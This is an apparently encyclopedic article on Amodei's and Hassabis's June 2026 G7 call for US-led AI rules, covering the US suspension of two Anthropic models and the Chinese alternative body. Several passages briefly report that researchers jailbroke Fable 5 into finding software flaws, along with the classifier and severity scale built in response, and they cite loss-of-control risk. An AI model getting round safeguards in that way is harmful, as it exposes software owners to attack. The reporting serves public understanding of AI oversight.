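# The call by Amodei and Hassabis for a US-led coalition on AI rules at the June 2026 G7 summit

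## The Évian summit and the dispute over access to American AI models

On 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis, head of its competitor Google DeepMind, asked the leaders of the G7 to write international rules for AI under American leadership. They made the request at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. Two people with knowledge of the talks described it to CNBC on condition of anonymity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for an international forum on testing standards. The summit closed the same day without a binding commitment on AI. Five days before the lunch, the US government had forbidden Anthropic to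 let any foreigner use its two newest models, and both were still offline worldwide when the lunch took place.

### The G7 and its record on AI

The Group of Seven consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. The group's leaders first met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975. It has no founding treaty, no court and no power to make law. Each year a different member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. France held the presidency in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027.

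The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate drafts of G7 statements in the months before a summit. The leaders must adopt each statement unanimously, so any member can keep a sentence out. French president Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the Évian summit, counted nine statements there, all unanimous (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Their subjects ranged from geopolitics to cancer, but none was devoted to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The statements are political promises, so a member government that wants to bind companies has to pass a law or have a regulator make a rule.

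Governments tend to keep such promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put members' compliance with the group's AI and quantum-computing commitments at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, in Canada, the average was 91% and the American score 84%. But the promises were mild, and a government could score well on them without restraining any AI developer. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the leaders undertook in 2025 to expand the use of AI in the public sector, help smaller firms adopt it, deal with its energy demand and widen partnerships with developing countries. They added the word "voluntarily" to their promise to share knowledge and access with local universities.

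The G7's main attempt to influence developers directly is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its presidency in 2023. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The Italian and Canadian presidencies of 2024 and 2025 advanced a voluntary reporting framework. Participating companies describe how they assess and reduce the risks of their systems, and companies that stay out face no penalty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, supports the work.

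Under France's presidency, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May 2026. They praised a revised version of the reporting framework and noted that many more companies had joined it. They acknowledged that AI systems can have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that malicious actors may misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. In response, they favoured "a pro-innovation approach" in which governments should understand advanced AI better. The French presidency would also open discussions with the OECD and an international network of AI evaluation bodies on making different methods of risk assessment comparable. The British government's page *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists this part under "AI safety", though the ministers wrote of "secure AI". The ministers set no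 test that a model must pass before release, and they did not consider what should happen if one member cut the others off from a model, as the United States did two weeks later.

### The order of 12 June and how it ended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including health care, power and water providers, access to Mythos through the programme so that they could scan their own systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss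 AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had issued it under national security export controls. Such controls usually stop goods or technology at a border, but this order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

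The measure was a directive to one company about two models, though Kirton, writing on the eve of the lunch, called it an executive order that closed America's latest and best AI to the other G7 countries. The President had signed an executive order on AI ten days earlier, but that order concerned voluntary testing.

The stated reason for the order was the risk that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, prompting them in ways that bypass their safeguards, and use them for malicious ends. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details. By the day of the order, the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and on 30 June it traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same flaws. That may well be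 right, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had more to lose from the order than anyone. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the centre would describe its judgment the same way, the order is harder to explain.

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear, technically grounded criteria. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a widely used product over one narrow finding, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The Next Web's reporter saw a tension in Amodei's asking Washington to lead the world on AI five days after it had taken his products offline. The tension is real but smaller than it looks,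 because Anthropic had objected to the procedure.

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were poor for other reasons too. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Trump had called the firm "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, as The National (2026) noted. Talks between the company and Commerce officials were still under way when the summit opened on Monday 15 June, The Next Web reported. Leaders at Évian were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies regain access to the models. Diplomats called those conversations "delicate and evolving" on the day of the lunch.

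Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, said the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" (Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Making China the elephant in the room'*). People in Brussels spoke of an American "kill switch". Bertuzzi, in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, pointed out that this fear existed before the order, which had now provided an example of it.

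The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a first set of American users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world. It is less clear whether foreign organisations that had used Mythos regained access. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over wider access for its domestic and international Glasswing partners. A one-line update the next day announced that access to both models was back, without specifying for whom.

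As part of the product's return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The scale would score how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the gain covers, how easily the technique can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

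It is unclear how much of this the government demanded. Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves, and other governments had no visible part in it. Anthropic wanted the arrangement turned into regulation that would bind all frontier developers equally, and hoped it might become a "template for effective global coordination". None of this existed yet on 17 June, and the leaders at the summit could not know how long the models would remain unavailable.

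### Who was at the lunch

The lunch was the closing session of the three-day summit. Its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The lunch lasted for hours and Altman was the first chief executive to speak, an OpenAI official said in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

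Macron said all the G7 leaders attended, along with the leaders of the partner countries France had invited: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Ursula von der Leyen spoke for the European Commission. Trump brought the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Amodei therefore made his case in front of Lutnick, whose department had shut down his models. Amodei sat beside Macron, and Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

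Reports disagree on the number of executives. French officials gave out eleven names on 12 June, in a list that Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* described as "non-exhaustive". POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) also gives eleven. The National counted twelve invitations, Macron spoke of "around a dozen" and the Associated Press reported "more than a dozen". Twelve is the best supported number. The French list did not include the Italian company Domyn, which both the Associated Press and CNBC placed at the lunch. Adding it gives the following list.

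| Country | Company and executive |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta (Alexandr Wang), OpenAI (Sam Altman), Salesforce (Marc Benioff) |
| Canada | Cohere (Aidan Gomez) |
| France | Mistral AI (Arthur Mensch) |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs (Robin Rombach) |
| India | Sarvam AI (Pratyush Kumar on the French list, Vivek Raghavan according to The National) |
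| Italy | Domyn (Uljan Sharka) |
| Japan | Sakana AI (Ren Ito) |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia (Victor Riparbelli) |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. Bertuzzi, like most reporters, therefore counted it as American, which made five American executives and one from each of the other countries. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took the presence of a company from every member as a sign that none of the others wished to depend on the United States. This is a plausible reading of France's motives, but the guests did not necessarily have equal influence, since the models then in dispute came from one American laboratory and the other two leading developers in the room were also American.

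Kirton noted that G7 leaders had given business executives a formal summit session once before, in 2011 at Deauville, also in France, when President Nicolas Sarkozy invited the heads of internet companies. (Another page by the G7 Research Group, the University of Toronto team to which Kirton belongs, calls the Évian lunch the first such meeting, but the Deauville session suggests otherwise.) AI had also been on the leaders' agenda before, when Italy devoted a session to it in 2024. Behram (2026) writes in *The Company They Keep* that the novelty was the presence of the chiefs of the three leading laboratories at the same summit, as partners of governments that had until recently treated them as subjects of regulation.

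### How the closed session became known

Journalists could not attend the lunch, so every account of it comes from participants or people who had spoken to them. Most of these sources had an interest in how the lunch was portrayed.

The public record of the discussion leans towards OpenAI's version because OpenAI said the most about it. The company released remarks by Altman, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters afterwards. Lehane described "a coalescing" of governments and companies around a forum for safety standards, with the United States in the lead. Altman had proposed the forum himself. An OpenAI official was also Semafor's source for Carney's comparison of such a forum with the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation. Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC, while Google DeepMind and Carney's office did not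 immediately respond. Lehane's account of how others received the idea therefore needs support from other sources, although Altman's remarks are reliable evidence of what he proposed.

There is some support, but less than "coalescing" suggests. Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press that participants had discussed a "number of proposals" and said, "I think the consensus was we need something." Riparbelli of Synthesia told POLITICO after the meeting that "everybody knows" how important it is for the G7 countries and their allies to "band together". Both run companies that stand to gain from closer cooperation among democracies, but they spoke under their own names and neither was promoting OpenAI's plan.

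Macron reported at his closing press conference that there was broad consensus on a platform through which democracies would cooperate on common standards. He was hosting the last G7 summit of his presidency and wanted both a success and continued French access to American models. The unnamed diplomats who talked about access that week had similar motives. The Financial Times broke the news of the trusted partners scheme before the lunch, so its report is evidence about the negotiations around the summit, not about what Amodei or Hassabis said there. Later writers have sometimes conflated the scheme with the proposed US-led coalition. Bitter, for example, describes the coalition as being carried out through a trusted partner programme.

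CNBC is the main source for the proposed coalition. Two unnamed people told it that Amodei and Hassabis called for American leadership, and one of them and a third person said that Carney agreed. The details of Amodei's proposal, on access to models and trade in chips, come from a single source. Quartz (2026) reported that the two men "jointly" urged the plan, but the remarks that Axios separately confirmed read like two speeches. Axios quotes Hassabis as asking for "a U.S.-led standards body", which confirms that he called for American leadership. The only remark it reports from Amodei is a plea for democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter", which does not mention who should lead them.

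## Amodei's proposal: a coalition of democracies that shuts out China

At the lunch in Évian, Amodei asked the leaders for common conditions on the use of the most capable AI models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work against the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Reports of the lunch give little more detail. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from the same month, covers most of the same ground and gives his reasons, so it is the best guide to what he meant. However, the essay describes a coalition of sovereign democracies without putting the United States in charge, and only the reports of the lunch mention American leadership.

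### What Amodei reportedly asked for

The phrase "structured access" comes from one of CNBC's anonymous sources, whose account The Next Web relayed. It means letting chosen users or countries use a model under set conditions. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and customers reach it through accounts that the developer can limit, monitor or close. Anthropic already ran Project Glasswing this way. To extend the method to countries, governments would have to agree on who qualifies, what each user may do, who checks compliance, and who may withdraw permission. Amodei is not reported to have answered these questions. After the order of 12 June, the power to withdraw permission must have mattered most to his listeners.

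There are also technical obstacles. Any scheme that separates members from outsiders needs a reliable check on users' nationality, which Anthropic did not have when the order came. Structured access also cannot control the use of "open-weight" models, because their developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can run a copy. Mistral, whose chief executive attended the lunch, publishes the weights of many of its models, and so do the leading Chinese developers. Altman said there that access should be wide once safeguards exist.

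The reports differ slightly on chips. The Next Web reports that Amodei asked for a chip trade that excludes China, while Quartz reports that he asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China. Export limits are the smaller request, since the United States already has them and its allies would only have to do the same. A trading area would also oblige members to supply one another. In the essay, Amodei wanted both: members would "freely share" chips and the machines for making them, and would together deny them to adversaries. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step and urged allied democracies to consider similar measures. The United States needs its allies because no single country makes an advanced chip, so controls are incomplete if one of the countries involved ignores them. American companies design most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company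 manufactures most of them, and its factories depend on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

A loose group of this kind, Pax Silica, existed before the summit. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined at its second meeting on 25 and 26 June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories after that meeting. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and the projects described in the paper are meant to keep goods moving among partners, for example by tracking shipments through Panama's ports. Amodei's plan would also require all members to shut out China.

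The remarks about cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence reached the public as a single line, but Amodei's essay gives more detail. It proposes that regulators in different countries compare how they measure these risks and agree on compatible standards, so that companies need not face a new set of rules in each country. Police and intelligence agencies would work together to track misuse, such as attempts by terrorists to build biological weapons with AI. Under the heading of mutual defence, Amodei also proposed that members jointly secure enough AI-led cyberdefence, AI-powered drones and classified computing power, and share intelligence collected with the help of AI. No account of the lunch mentions drones or a defence pact, and liking the idea of cooperating against hackers did not commit a leader to a military alliance.

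The Financial Times reported, from people familiar with the discussions, that Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". This is the best attested of his remarks but also the vaguest, and other journalists interpreted it in different ways. National Technology News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei tells G7 to 'resist temptation to splinter' over AI* connects it with the rollout of advanced models, and adds that Amodei sympathised with countries that wanted to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, took it to be about differing approaches to regulation. Axios explained it as a call for democracies to join together as AI leaders against authoritarian governments. The rollout of models seems the most likely subject, since Amodei spoke in the week of the export order. A government that withholds models from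 its allies divides the democracies, and so does an ally that decides to build its own. Amodei could make this point to Trump and Macron at once without naming either.

Financial News' *Anthropic CEO Tells G7 Leaders to Resist the Temptation of AI Fragmentation* (2026), a fuller summary of the same report, adds that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all warned of bioterrorism and cyber threats if democracies failed to cooperate under American leadership. This supports CNBC's account, because the Financial Times had its own sources. However, the wording about American leadership is a Korean newspaper's paraphrase and may be stronger than the original.

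According to a blunter account, also anonymously sourced, Amodei called for a US-led coalition of democracies that would control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. In the same account, he forecast that models would be better than humans at everything within one to two years and warned that AI could become the dominant source of economic and military power. These remarks are consistent with his earlier statements. He had written in the essay that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that AI would then be the dominant source of power for any nation. In January, according to Semafor, he said world-transforming AI was perhaps two years away.

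### The case he made in writing

Amodei began the essay by arguing that AI advances much faster than Congress legislates. In four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, whereas Congress can take several years to pass a law. Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests and reporting serious incidents. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei defended this caution by arguing that rules written before a danger is visible tend to address the wrong problems. He wrote that Anthropic had seen this repeatedly in its own voluntary safety policy, where minor requirements could take up nearly all the compliance effort while serious risks turned up elsewhere. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier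 Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws showed, in his view, that the risks had arrived.

He therefore proposed to regulate frontier models as the United States regulates aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a design before it carries passengers, and can ground it afterwards. Anthropic's proposal for AI would work in a similar order:

1. A model comes under the law if its training used more than a set amount of computing power.
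2. A qualified third party tests it for danger in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester may be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
3. If the results show an unacceptable risk, the government may block or deter the model's deployment.

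Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft, let testers attack their systems, and promptly report incidents in the four areas. Amodei wanted the power to block models to be limited to those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The directive of 12 June would hardly have met this standard. Amodei also wrote that governments may need harsher measures than testing if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airliners.

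Amodei described the coalition, the international half of his plan, as a coordinated version of his domestic proposals together with an effort to "lock down" the supply chain. It would begin with like-minded democracies and steadily increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. He thought the benefits might persuade more reluctant countries to accept these conditions, and that ideally the whole world would. China could therefore join in principle, but its government would have to give up much of its present system of surveillance and political control to meet the conditions, so the plan does shut China out for the foreseeable future.

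The United States, the coalition's proposed leader, had not accepted the proposed rules either. Under the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing or clearance. Amodei welcomed it as a small step. But the safety case for the coalition depends on having both strict rules about who may buy chips and compulsory tests for the models that members build with them. A coalition that followed US policy as it stood in June 2026 would have had only the chip rules.

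Put as a series of premises, the argument runs as follows:

- AI will soon decide which countries hold military and economic power.
- If autocracies hold the strongest AI, they may be able to make repression permanent.
- Nobody can build the strongest AI without chips and machines that democracies control.
- Democracies that act together can therefore secure a lead, and a lead gives them time to make AI safe.

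Amodei concluded that democracies should share the supply chain among themselves and deny it to others.

To show what AI could do for military power, he imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on strategy, drone production, weapons research and so on. A country facing such an opponent, or even one three years ahead, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. This illustration proves nothing by itself, but it is hard to dismiss the underlying claim that, if AI can do most intellectual work, a country with far more of it will design, produce and plan faster than its rivals. The illustration leaves out the time needed to turn ideas into factories and armies, and a rival with nuclear weapons can deter a better-equipped enemy in the meantime.

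Amodei fears permanent repression for two reasons. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and fully automated forces would not refuse. AI could also read available information about everybody at once and infer private details that no police force has the staff to uncover. Amodei applied both points to democracies too. He wanted to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop American agencies from buying bulk data about citizens. This makes his argument more consistent than a simple contrast between good and bad governments, but he did not say who would judge whether a member, including the United States, still qualifies.

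Chips are the one ingredient of AI that outsiders cannot easily copy or download, and Amodei has for years treated them as the point where policy can work. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he compared selling American AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overdrawn, since chips, unlike warheads, have many peaceful uses, but it shows how important he thinks chips are.

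The moral case for the proposal rests mostly on the claim that a lead would make AI development safer, which Amodei's June essay hardly argues for. His long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, so they could build AI more carefully while staying ahead. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A government with a two-year lead can hold back a model for three months of testing and stay ahead, whereas one whose rival is a month behind will hesitate to do so. But a government might not use its lead to be more careful, and export controls alone cannot ensure that it does.

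### How far exclusion would hold China back

The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first report Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Amodei credited American export controls with a major part in the overall American lead. Yet Chinese models are closer to the frontier than a five-to-one disadvantage in hardware would suggest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that China's open-weight models were closing the gap.

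In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers follow the frontier closely. It blames evasion of export controls, by smuggling chips or by other means, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and acquires some of that model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The company argues that if the United States and its allies stop both, they may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

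This diagnosis explains why Amodei asked for both structured access and chip controls. Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers, so a chip ban doesn't prevent it, and limits on access don't stop hardware smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in a third country's data centres without importing any. In September, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on this practice as well as on smuggling, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The need for inspections is a better reason for a coalition than shared values, because only the governments of the countries where the data centres stand can inspect them.

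Another possible explanation is that Chinese engineers have learned to do more with fewer chips. In that case, stricter controls would hold them back less than Anthropic expects, and would meanwhile give Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed home market. The figures on computing power are consistent with either explanation, and they do not show how much computing power in other countries is used by Chinese customers. Anthropic knows more about distillation than most outsiders because it can see suspicious use of its own models. But it also competes with the Chinese developers whom the controls would hurt, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the report that Stan describes. This commercial motive does not make Anthropic's estimate wrong, but it does mean that a government should have its own figures before it reorganises a trade on the basis of Anthropic's.

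Even the lead Anthropic hopes for is shorter than Amodei's argument seems to require. The swordsmen in his analogy were three years behind, while Anthropic thinks a lead of one to two years is attainable. The two claims can be reconciled if AI speeds up its own development, as the company expects, because a year's lead may then matter far more than it does today. But the same acceleration would leave less calendar time for safety work.

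Open-weight models also weaken the plan. Amodei wanted countries that stayed out of the coalition to be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is much smaller for a government that can download a capable Chinese model and run it on its own machines, even if the model is some way behind the best American one. For dangers such as cyberattacks, the model being a little behind is also little reassurance, because nobody can recall it or monitor how it is used.

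### Whether a bloc speeds up the race

Amodei had already proposed a similar alliance, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer those that supported the alliance a share in the benefits of AI. Eventually, he argued, even the adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same terms.

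Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the entente a delusion because it assumed that the winner of the race would control what it had built. Tegmark thought that developers were closer to building AI that outperforms humans at everything than to knowing how to control it. If so, whoever builds it first loses along with everybody else, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off. He wanted each country to impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, and to develop AI as tools that people can control.

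The objection holds whatever one's view of China, and would apply equally to a race among democracies. It most damages the 2024 entente, because scaling up quickly was part of that plan. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a related point in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that he compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Any politician who accepts the picture of Marines and swordsmen will find it hard to vote for a delay.

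Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. The June essay added a call for compulsory testing in four areas, including loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, partly because progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. He still rejected standing aside. Not building AI, he wrote, would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast would be reckless.

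His answer to Tegmark is that caution by one side alone would change who wins the race without making it safer. In June Anthropic had said the same about a pause, arguing that if a single laboratory stopped, another would take the lead (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be hard, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", the equipment has many other uses, and whoever cheated could take the lead. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in December Amodei supported a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he doubted that such an agreement would last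 and preferred national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation.

After the September essay, the state-owned Global Times gathered three researchers to argue that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking both cooperation with China and its containment. One of them, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's help, yet proposed restricting China's chips, computing power and models and openly sought to widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The ministry's reaction is somewhat more understandable given that Amodei had put much the same idea to the president and the commerce secretary in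 person at Évian.

The charge of contradiction is weaker than it sounds. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union for decades and still negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with it. Anthropic supports US efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety, and argues that a large lead would help those efforts. But the Cold War precedent supports Amodei only in part, because satellites could count missile silos, and Anthropic says training runs can't be observed that way. An AI treaty would need inspectors inside data centres, and therefore much more goodwill or pressure than the missile treaties did.

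Amodei's tone may also be an obstacle. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but conceded that it did not study political leaders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made a similar complaint about the June essay. Governments often negotiate with people who insult them, so harsh words alone are unlikely to prevent talks. A chip embargo without a credible offer to lift it is a bigger obstacle. Amodei offers China membership, but on conditions that its government would read as a demand to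 change how it rules. If the aim is a verified slowdown, a narrower deal that trades chips for inspections would have a better chance, but he did not propose one in the June essay or, as far as the reports show, at the lunch.

### China's alternative

The Chinese government had been making the opposite case all month. On 5 June its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for dialogue and said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). On 17 June, the day of the lunch, foreign minister Wang Yi spoke at the launch of a white paper on "more just and equitable" global governance. He said that China was speeding up its preparations for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes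 wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Quartz (2026) juxtaposed his offer of a body open to any nation with the meeting in France, to which China was not invited.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a global AI cooperation body in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping took up the plan at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits".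 Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and to guide AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction for all humanity. The organisation is not a UN body, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, presents it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

Xi opened the conference the next day. He called the organisation an answer to the call of the "Global South", the poorer countries outside the Western alliances, and promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he told the conference AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was not speaking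 of the Évian lunch, but the remark fits it well. The conference produced action plans on development and on ethical governance. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended.

There is demand for what China is offering. The UN panel's figures show that China has far less computing power than the United States, but that the two together hold about 90% of the world's total. Tanner and colleagues report that before the UN's dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, governments ranked help with building up their capacities first, while most other groups in the consultation put safety first. At that meeting, Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, and American officials argued that heavy regulation would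 stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Amodei's coalition would also share benefits with developing countries, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines, but it would impose political conditions that the Chinese plan does not.

Because the organisation sets no conditions, it is easy to join, but this also limits what it can do about dangerous models. Its published aims include safety, but accounts of the agreement mention no compulsory tests and no power to stop a model's release. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are among the founders, so an agreement to limit surveillance or repression is unlikely. China proposed and hosts the organisation, so it will presumably have more say than the language of consultation suggests.

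Membership nevertheless grew quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Fudan University (2026) adds Georgia and Tanzania, bringing the total to at least 36. Some members did not choose between the two sides. Brazil's leader attended the lunch at Évian as Macron's guest, and Brazil became a founder of China's organisation a month later. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and China's organisation in July. Amodei's plan works by putting countries outside the coalition at a disadvantage, and a country that can belong to both groups has little reason to accept that disadvantage.

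## Hassabis's proposal: a technical standards body led by the United States

At the same lunch, Hassabis asked the leaders for an American-led technical body that would set standards for frontier models. This was a smaller request than Amodei's, since a government could accept common tests without changing whom it sells chips to. Four weeks later, on 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which described the proposed body in more detail. The essay models it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

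### What he said at the lunch

In the remarks that Axios confirmed, Hassabis said the body would "ideally" cooperate closely with the international democratic community. According to Sky News' *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026), he wanted "a body that increases trust", supported by the leading laboratories and able to adapt its standards every quarter as new risks became clear. He told the leaders he had been working on the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) later reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials.

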